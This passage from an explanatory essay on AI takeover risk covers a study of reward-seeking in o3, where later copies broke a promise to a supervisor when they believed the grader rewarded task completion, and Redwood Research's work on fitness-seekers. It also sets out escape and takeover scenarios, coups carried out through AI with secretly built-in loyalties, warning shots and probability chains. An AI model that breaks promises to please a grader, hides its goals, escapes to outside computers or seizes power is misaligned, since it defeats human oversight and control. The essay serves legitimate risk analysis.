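Barnett's argument also applies only to violent or unlawful takeover. The commenter who raised the first objection described AIs that persuade people to adopt a new ideology and submit voluntarily. Barnett conceded that his argument did not address a future in which people peacefully hand control to AIs over time. That could happen even if no AI preferred conquest to trade.

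### What training makes models want

The values in the inequality are hard to observe in real systems, but researchers have begun to measure how training changes some of them. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for outputs that a grader, often an automated one, scores highly. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, called *reward-seeking*. Developers can't tell the two apart as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

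*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or developers. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behaved differently, the difference showed whose preferences the model followed. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or realise that it was being tested.

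The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then examined copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a training run aimed at improving its capabilities, with no safety training. Some tests concerned trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in some tasks and mixed in others.

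Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues compared an early copy of the model with a late one.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
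| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A test where the model could falsify reports produced a similar pattern.

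This is good evidence that the late copy's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because it comes from a single training run and mostly short, simple tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

The results are far from showing that a reward-seeking model has a motive for takeover. A model might want reward as an end in itself, or it might please the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining until it has more influence. The second motive could easily lead it to attempt a takeover, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the first.

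A model that wants only reward may not care about a long enough stretch of the future to seize power. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a typical reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. If an episode is one short coding task, the model has no time to take over. If the model treats months of work as a single episode, takeover becomes a more plausible way to secure its reward.

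Such a model would also be easy to satisfy, since its developers can give it a high score. Separate copies would not automatically be allies, because one copy would report another's misbehaviour if reporting earned it a reward.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nevertheless argues that reward-seekers could become dangerous. A system that was nearly certain of winning might prefer to control its own reward rather than rely on people to keep providing it. This is the classic argument with *p* close to 1 and *A* only slightly greater than *S*. Someone else who wanted power could also get the system's help by promising it reward.

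An AI's motives might also change during use. In an analysis it describes as speculative, Redwood Research suggests that one copy working on a very ambitious task could develop a longer-term goal and pass it on to other copies through shared memory. If this is right, a test of a model's motives before release could be out of date after a few weeks of work.

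## Disempowerment: what counts as the outcome and how it can come about

An AI system could gain a great deal of power without anyone else losing any. If it designed and sold a much cheaper battery, it might earn a fortune while making its customers better off. So a forecast that AI systems will become powerful doesn't show that people will lose power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power, and asks what else would have to be true for people to lose theirs.

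### What people could lose

Bales adopts Carlsmith's rough definition of power as the kind of thing, such as money or computers, that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. This is *power-to*, a capacity to get things done. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense, but an agent can gain power-to without making anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients benefit too.

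Humans will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain it. The prediction that AI systems will gain power is about power-to, because that is what helps with almost any goal. Only with power-over is one party's gain always another's loss.

Bales distinguishes three forms that human disempowerment could take:

- *Domination.* AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Not all power over people is illegitimate. A basketball coach may decide how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit.
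- *Incapacitation.* People lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter.
- *Disenfranchisement.* Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to disempowerment as defined earlier, the lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. It can occur without incapacitation, since people might live comfortably with no say in humanity's future. A war that starved millions but left human governments in charge would incapacitate many people without disenfranchising humanity.

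The concept of domination makes it harder to separate the ability to take over from an actual takeover. Some philosophers hold that one party dominates another merely by being able to control it at will. On that view, AI systems with that ability would already dominate humanity, even if they never used it. Bales focuses on power that AI systems actually exercise, which keeps the ability separate from the outcome.

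Bales also describes a borderline case of disempowerment, in which AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy but leave Earth to humans, perhaps because humans have weapons that would do too much damage to an attacker. He counts humanity as largely disenfranchised, because it has no say in most of what civilisation becomes, but he leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. If people on Earth really could keep deciding their own future, the case would not meet the definition used here.

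### From AI power to human loss

AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Either reason would apply only if the systems' abilities fell within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems could not control people, and much stronger ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. Even inside the zone, trade might serve the systems better than force, for reasons like those Barnett gave.

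People could also lose out if AI systems took the land, energy and materials that people need. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because a system might take resources even from people who were neither useful nor threatening to it. How much it would take depends on whether its goals are *broadly scoped*, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. A system that only has to advise on one share trade in the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. Bales adds that many systems with modest needs might together deprive people of resources.

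He ends with ten claims that bear on whether AI power would lead to radical disempowerment. Most of them correspond to factors already discussed:

- *Motive.* Some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broadly scoped, people will lack enough control over those goals, and the goals will give the systems reasons to seek power.
- *Capability and opportunity.* Some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, such systems will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
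- *The effect on people.* There is a Goldilocks zone, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems will seek power-to in situations where their gain deprives others.

The last group is easy to overlook, because one can establish motive, capability and opportunity without explaining why people would end up worse off. Bales does not think all ten claims have to be true, or that disempowerment would be certain if they were. He finds the case relatively strong if one accepts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

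### Failures that people can correct

Even when AI systems take power from people, people may get it back. The examples below use Alder, the invented system from the first section.

| What happens | Example | What people have lost |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt | Alder steals a password to widen its access, and an alarm exposes it within the hour | Nothing lasting |
| A costly but reversible failure | Copies of Alder control a country's power grid for a month before engineers regain it | Lives and money, but not the power to recover |
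| Permanent disempowerment | Copies of Alder control power, factories and armies, and nobody can ever dislodge them | The power to decide humanity's future |
| Existential catastrophe | The copies also use their control in ways that destroy most of what a good future could have contained | Humanity's long-term potential |

During the month-long seizure of the grid, people could not be sure which row they were in, because an observer can see that people have lost control without yet knowing whether the loss is permanent.

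Carlsmith uses *correction* for cases in which people notice that an AI system is seeking power and stop it from gaining or keeping that power. He gives several reasons to expect a good deal of correction. Weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where they will get caught, so people should receive what he calls *warning shots* before the most dangerous systems arrive. To seize power on a large scale, a system might also need more computing power, but a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. Developing new weapons can take laboratories, workers and months of experiments, all of which are hard to hide.

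A serious incident could also make later ones less likely. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. Carlsmith points out that the United States cut back on nuclear power after several well-known accidents, and that societies have largely refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

However, developers can know about a problem and still fail to solve it, because some apparent solutions only hide it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary example from a simulation of evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms multiplied, so his program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop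 copying themselves until it was over. Ofria then randomised the test environment, and they evolved to stop copying themselves some of the time, which allowed enough of them to pass the test.

Warning shots may also become rarer as systems become more capable, even if they are no safer, because a system that can predict which attempts will fail has a reason not to make them. People can miss the warnings they do get, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

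Other obstacles to correction are political and economic. If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, cautious developers will fall behind unless everyone accepts the same limits. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about global warming in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021. If AI abilities grew very quickly, people would have much less time to respond.

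People might also decide that correcting a system would do too much damage. If it had hidden copies of itself all over the world, removing them might require shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Carlsmith considers whether humans would share power with such a system instead, but he doubts that the arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

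These arguments make correction plausible, but they don't show that it is reliable. Evidence that people have contained past failures is most useful when the next system is only slightly more capable and its developers have changed whatever caused the earlier failure. It is less useful if the system has learned from those incidents what its overseers look for.

### Why permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe

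Carlsmith treats the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise because someone could expect AI systems to take over but also to lead happy lives, satisfy many preferences or share some human values.

Ord's definition allows for this, because the "humanity" whose long-term potential matters includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create. If AI systems were moral agents and built a wonderful civilisation, they might fulfil that potential even if biological humans had no power.

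Carlsmith nevertheless expects disempowerment to be catastrophic. He doubts that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. He argues by analogy that an AI programmed to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, but would not come to see that it ought to win. He finds it harder to assess the hope that intelligent agents would cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but he notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities, and that AI systems far more powerful than people might have little to gain from treating people well.

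He objects to humans losing control before they understand the options well enough to choose. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI systems forever. He accepts that some systems may deserve moral concern and even political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be right.

Disempowerment and extinction are also different, though each makes the other more likely. Bales observes that human survival currently depends on many decisions made by people, most of whom care whether humanity survives. Disempowerment would remove that protection. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence over civilisation.

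### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning how to reduce the risk of AI takeover should care most about the *point of no return*, the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. That day could come years before superhuman AI arrives or there is an obvious explosion in economic growth.

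Suppose copies of Alder escape in March to so many outside computers that nobody could realistically remove them, and they seize power the following January. A historian would date the takeover to January, but work on better containment that began in June would be three months too late, even though human governments still appeared to be in charge.

Kokotajlo sketches three ways this could happen. A company might be about to deploy a misaligned superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, while other developers are so close to building their own that stopping the first company would achieve little. Narrower AI systems might spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, until economic and political pressure made it impossible to change course. Or persuasion tools might divide society so badly that governments and AI companies could no longer take the risk seriously.

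In the last of these cases, the AI systems in use might be good at persuasion and unremarkable at everything else. The point of no return could therefore come before any single system had the capability, opportunity and motive to take over. People would already have lost their chance to prevent a later system from having all three, and checking existing systems for them would not reveal this.

The date also depends on who might intervene and what they could do. A researcher with a promising idea may run out of time while a government could still shut down the data centres. Because Kokotajlo defines the point by people's ability to reduce the risk, passing it would not make a takeover certain; the dangerous system might still fail for reasons nobody had planned. A forecast of "when AI takes over" should therefore specify whether it means the visible seizure of power or the last chance to prevent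 it, and if the latter, whose last chance.

### Two routes without a power-seeking AI

The scenarios discussed so far involve AI systems that seek power. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a person or small group uses AI to seize power. Neither would count towards a forecast limited to AI systems seizing power for themselves.

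| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks control | AI systems | Perhaps nobody | A person or small group |
| What the AI has to be able to do | Overcome human opposition | Replace people in most kinds of work | Replace the people whose help a ruler would otherwise need |
| How the AI gets its access | From its operators or by its own efforts | From companies, governments and consumers that prefer it | From leaders who already have authority over it |
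| Who is in control afterwards | AI systems | No human, in the extreme case | A few humans, at least at first |

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present largely because they cannot function without people. People have some explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy, but governments also need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

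If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would depend less on people. Companies that insisted on close human supervision might lose to faster competitors that did not. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to be less responsive to their people. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and that restraint would disappear if machines replaced them.

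People might at first grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, yet remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs even while economic statistics looked strong.

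Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people with AI.

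None of this requires an AI system to have a motive for gaining power or to attempt it, since each one might do exactly the job its operator gave it. It doesn't require takeover capability either, at least at the start, because a system can be better than people at accounting, design or government administration and still be unable to defeat them. By the end, AI systems might run enough of the economy and the armed forces to jointly have takeover capability, but they would not need to use it. Opportunity is abundant because people keep providing it.

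*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a closely related term, *gradual loss of control*, for smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. It classifies this risk as unintentional and involving many agents, which means that much of the risk has to be managed in society after deployment, for instance by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would not need a critical event.

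*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still essential to many kinds of work, institutions would still have to accommodate them. Given recent progress, the possibility of such a stop offers little reassurance.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson makes the stronger objection that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than everyone losing it. People would still own companies, land and computers after their wages disappeared, and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might drive them down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. As owners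 and consumers, people would still decide what the economy produced.

Davidson also doubts that heads of state and of leading AI companies would let themselves lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. And because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it unfolded and respond with the help of better AI.

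Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Formal authority also doesn't guarantee real power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. AI systems that served the state as an institution might similarly leave its nominal leaders with little to decide. Some leaders might knowingly accept this in exchange for wealth and status during their lifetimes.

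The British monarchy shows that formal and real power can separate, but the example supports this argument less than it first seems to. Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused. This looks more like a series of seizures than a gradual loss that nobody chose.

Davidson constructs a version that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems do not seek power, but they do not fully serve people's interests either. People gain an advantage over their neighbours by handing more control to AI, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals. They also come to prefer AI systems that play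 down the danger. Those who resist these changes have a shrinking share of the economy.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that follow their instructions while the institutions around them stop serving people. Davidson would call many such systems misaligned, because they fail to tell people the truth or represent their interests. On either description, gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system having the goal of gaining power. It may still depend on the dispositions of AI systems, since people could stop it more easily if those systems reliably warned them and acted on their behalf.

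Davidson's point about time is the hardest to answer. People would have years to notice falling wages and weakening elections, far more warning than a sudden takeover would give. But warning helps only while people can still act on it together. If they depended on AI systems for news and advice, and on the state for their income, their loss of power could become irreversible long before anyone was short of food.

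### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. AI systems could replace all these people. According to the paper, the danger would come mainly from heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, who could put AI systems loyal only to themselves into armies and government offices. A company's chief executive could also keep the most capable systems from everyone else and use them to design weapons or plan a campaign.

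In these cases a person, rather than the AI system, has the motive. The system supplies most of the capability, and the person's position supplies much of the opportunity. If obedience were all that guided it, the version of Alder that is content to obey would seize a parliament on the chief executive's orders, even though it would never seize a data centre for itself. This would not be an attempt by Alder in the sense defined earlier, because somebody else would get the power. An auditor who correctly established that Alder had no desire for power could therefore still miss the danger.

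An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. The report describes a hypothetical government AI project in 2030 whose director, Nathan Reeves, has AI researchers build hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The US military adopts those systems after they pass its security tests. When Reeves disagrees with the President about a foreign conflict, he orders combat robots to surround the White House.

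Developers could try to prevent this by training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, just as they train them to refuse to help build a bomb. A plotter would then need a system that would cooperate, as well as a motive. But the most likely plotters include the people who control the training. They could remove the refusals or add a secret loyalty, and researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Refusals would help more against someone who had to rely on a system that others had trained and could inspect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend outside checks, including audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security against tampering by insiders. Many of these checks would also help against an AI takeover.

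A coup in one country would not disempower humanity, but according to the report, similar methods could let someone take over the world, perhaps by starting with the country that leads in AI. Nearly everyone would then have lost the power to decide humanity's future, but one person or a small group would still have it. Bales would not call this disenfranchisement, since he counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence, though everyone except the dictator might notice little difference between disenfranchisement and this kind of rule.

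The dictator might not be secure either. A ruler who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems has nobody left who could restrain those systems. If they had obeyed only because the ruler was useful to them, the coup would have given them the opportunity they lacked, and they could then take power from the ruler without further violence, turning a human coup into an AI takeover.

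## Combining the steps into one probability

Someone with a view about each step may still want a single probability of takeover. The usual method is to multiply, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. For one AI system over a stated period, write *C* for takeover capability, *O* for opportunity, *M* for a motive strong enough to lead to an attempt, and *S* for success. The probability that all four hold is

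P(C, O, M, S) = P(C) × P(O | C) × P(M | C, O) × P(S | C, O, M),

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability. It is true of any four events, however closely they are connected, because each factor after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened.

P(O | C), for example, is the chance that a system able to take over will have, or find, the access it needs, rather than the chance that operators will give a typical AI system broad access. It could be higher or lower than for a typical system, since capability can increase or reduce opportunity. P(M | C, O) likewise concerns only capable systems that have the opportunity, including any that gained it by hiding their motives. The last factor can still be below 1 if the real opposition is stronger than assessors assumed.

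An assessor can take the steps in any order, but the order determines which probabilities to multiply. If the assessor starts with motive, the next factor could be the probability that a system with that motive is capable, which may differ from the probability that a system is capable regardless of motive.

### Steps with a common cause

Suppose we know that Alder, the invented system from the first section, is capable of takeover. Three steps remain: Alder gets broad access, its training leaves it with a motive to seize power, and it succeeds. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a probability of 0.8 in the careless world and 0.2 in the careful one. The steps are independent within each world.

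Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The correct calculation works out each world separately:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 0.26.

The first answer is less than half the true one because it leaves out how each step changes the probability of the next. If Alder gets broad access, we are probably in the careless world, where bad training and weak defences are also likely.

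| Step | Average probability | Probability given the earlier steps | Chance that the world is careless, once the step has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Motive | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Success | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.26 | |

Ignoring dependence can also make an estimate too high. Suppose half of all systems are capable of takeover, and operators give broad access to 80 per cent of the weak systems but only 20 per cent of the capable ones. Half of all systems then have broad access, so multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that 25 per cent of systems have both the capability and the access. The true share is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent.

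In practice, the steps probably depend on one another in both ways. Haste can cause several failures at once, but an early failure can also frighten people into preventing the next one.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics of long chains think that splitting a forecast into many steps usually lowers the estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, or about a 2 per cent chance of clearing all six. By the time Yudkowsky criticised the forecast in *The multiple stage fallacy* in 2016, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance that he would clear the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

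Yudkowsky describes three errors that tend to occur together:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps really happened.
- They forget that an outcome may have other routes, so that some of the listed steps are unnecessary.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Each extra step then lowers the product, and a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more steps.

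The third error comes from how people choose numbers. Splitting a step in two should not change the total probability. A step with a probability of 0.81, for example, might split into two steps with a probability of 0.9 each. Someone who thinks 0.9 is too confident and writes 0.7 for both gets a combined probability of 0.49 instead.

The Trump example is a fair illustration of the first error, but it doesn't show how common the error is. Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Market prices also reflected how Trump had won his early contests, whereas Silver made his estimate in 2015, before those contests took place.

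Yudkowsky also criticized a chain of about 30 probabilities that Jeff Kaufman had used to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that every figure was conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

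Another participant in the discussion explained why Kaufman's care might not have been enough. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3 per cent chance that a body would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Adjusting dozens of later figures for explanations like this is very hard.

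A similar dispute arose over a chain about AI. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70 per cent that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70 per cent that better methods work if it doesn't, 60 per cent that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and 20 per cent that the systems can't win anyway. The risk is what remains:

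0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

The blogger said he had conditioned each figure on the failure of the earlier safeguards. The AI alignment researcher Max Harms answered that saying so does not make it true. This matters for the blogger's two figures of 70 per cent, because if ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than he now expects, which should lower his confidence in the better methods too.

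### Soares's reply to Carlsmith

Soares applies the same criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). If people assign about 50 per cent to each of *n* steps to look reasonably uncertain, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64 (1.6 per cent), and three give 1 in 8 (12.5 per cent). Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent falls between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

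Soares assigned credences of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the steps in the three-premise version, which multiply to 77 per cent. For the six-premise version he quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had given too little weight to the connections between steps, and thought the real probability was higher than either figure.

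These numbers suggest that the form of the argument explains only a small part of the disagreement. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, but he and Carlsmith were about 70 points apart on the same three premises. They mainly disagreed about how AI development would go. Soares expected developers to deploy visibly unsafe systems. He also thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so people would rarely get a warning on that scale.

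That second claim is about dependence between premises 4 and 5, and Carlsmith had some sympathy with it. He said he had been thinking of revising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a closer connection between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. Raising it from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, would have increased his total from 5 to 9 per cent.

Carlsmith's general answer was that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should multiply the probabilities in such a case, taking care to divide the claim where its parts are separate and to make any common cause a premise of its own. In the example of the careless and careful worlds, the forecaster would first ask which kind of world it is.

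He suggested fast AI progress and general human incompetence as possible common causes of the premises in the argument about AI. But he saw little connection among how easy alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well people respond. He also thought three premises were close to the minimum the argument needs: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

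Forecasters disagreed in similar ways in response to Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Gregory Lewis wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps like this, though the longest chain he could remember using had four. People tend to overestimate how likely an early sign of trouble is to lead to something dramatic, and asking about each step corrects for that. He added that listing several plausible routes to an outcome can also mislead, by making the outcome look almost certain.

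Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the argument for AI risk depended on several things all happening. However, if one cause would explain several of them, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that cause directly. In Silver's case, the cause might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

Agreement between people who use the same chain does little to settle the dispute. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Rohin Shah reported that he had put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. This shows that another informed reader found the individual credences reasonable, but if six-step chains lower everyone's estimates, they would have lowered both of these.

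### Reversing the premises

People may also react differently to the same probability depending on whether they see it as a chance of disaster or a chance of safety. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on the draft, pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence that it won't happen, which seemed far too confident to him.

To counter such effects, Carlsmith restated his argument in an appendix as reasons why everything might turn out well. Each reversed premise is conditional on all the earlier ones being false.

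| Reversed premise, by 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|
| 1. It won't be feasible to build APS systems | 35% |
| 2. There won't be strong incentives to build them | 20% |
| 3. Practical alignment won't be much harder than the alternative | 60% |
| 4. The systems won't seek power in misaligned, high-impact ways | 35% |
| 5. Their power-seeking won't permanently disempower nearly everyone | 60% |
| 6. The disempowerment won't be an existential catastrophe | 5% |

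If any one of these is true, the catastrophe Carlsmith describes does not happen. All six must fail for it to happen, so the probability of avoiding it is

1 − (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95.

He also reversed the three-premise version, with credences of 35, 65 and 80 per cent, and again got about 95 per cent.

Carlsmith deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Soares objected that the reversal does not remove the bias from long chains. Someone who gives 50 per cent to each of the six reversed premises will conclude that the chance of safety is 63 in 64, the same answer as before. Carlsmith agreed that he had meant the reversal mainly as a check on people who think it virtuous to give a low probability to any claim.

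Soares proposed a different test, which is to treat survival as a chain of steps too. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. A forecaster might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares offered these figures as an illustration, not as his own view.

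Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three. People might manage with only ten years, for instance. Soares's chain leaves out some routes to survival and Carlsmith's leaves out some routes to catastrophe, so the two results are compatible. If the credences in both chains were right, the chance of catastrophe would be at least 5 per cent and at most 77.5 per cent. To narrow that range, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely catastrophe is in the futures that neither chain covers.

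### A two-step check

In another comment on the draft, Daniel Kokotajlo tested Carlsmith's 5 per cent by dividing the question by date. He asked for the chance that people would build APS systems by 2035, and then for the chance of existential catastrophe if they did. He put the first at 60 per cent and thought anything below 30 per cent unreasonable, but he guessed that Carlsmith would accept at least 10 per cent. He put the second at about 50 per cent. Even with the lowest figure for the first step,

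0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

The risk up to 2035 would then account for all of Carlsmith's 5 per cent, leaving none for the 35 years after that. So Kokotajlo concluded that the total risk by 2070 had to be significantly higher.

Carlsmith rejected the 50 per cent. His own credences imply a much lower figure, since the last five multiply to about 8 per cent:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08.

That 8 per cent is the chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible before 2070. If the chance were the same for systems that arrived by 2035, a 10 per cent chance of arrival by then would contribute only 0.8 percentage points to the total.

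The check therefore depends on whether early arrival would make the later steps much more dangerous. Kokotajlo thought it would, because AI would probably improve very quickly afterwards, there would be few or no warning shots, and researchers would have had less time to work on alignment. Carlsmith was less convinced that early arrival meant such rapid improvement, and he expected warning shots either way.

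The arrival date is another possible common cause. Carlsmith's first premise covers both systems that arrive in 2030 and systems that arrive in 2069, so his later credences must average over them. If early systems are much more dangerous, that average is easy to get wrong, and splitting the question by date makes the mistake easier to notice. But a two-step estimate is not automatically better. Kokotajlo's 50 per cent combines alignment, deployment, the systems' chances of winning and people's response in a single guess.

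### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the credences in a chain gives a probability for reaching the outcome by one route. If the credences are right, this product is a lower bound on the outcome's total probability, because other routes can only add to it. If they are too high, the product may exceed the true total.

How much the other routes add depends on how far they overlap. Suppose one route to disempowerment has a probability of 5 per cent and another has 3 per cent. If they can't both happen, the total is 8 per cent. If the second happens only when the first does, the total is still 5 per cent. If they are independent, it is

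1 − (0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 7.9%.

Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound even for existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because his premises exclude some of them. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that premise 2 requires, or people might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would rise by five percentage points, from 5 to 10 per cent, but he adds only a point or two for them.

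The bound is looser for broader questions. Bentham's Bulldog gave 8 per cent to catastrophe from people misusing AI, about three times his 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI, so the 2.6 per cent leaves out most of the catastrophic risk he saw from AI. Harms adds gradual disempowerment to the routes that the five stages do not handle well.

### Repeated chances

A low probability for one system can also become a high probability for many. If each of *n* chances has the same probability *p* of ending in takeover, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

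1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

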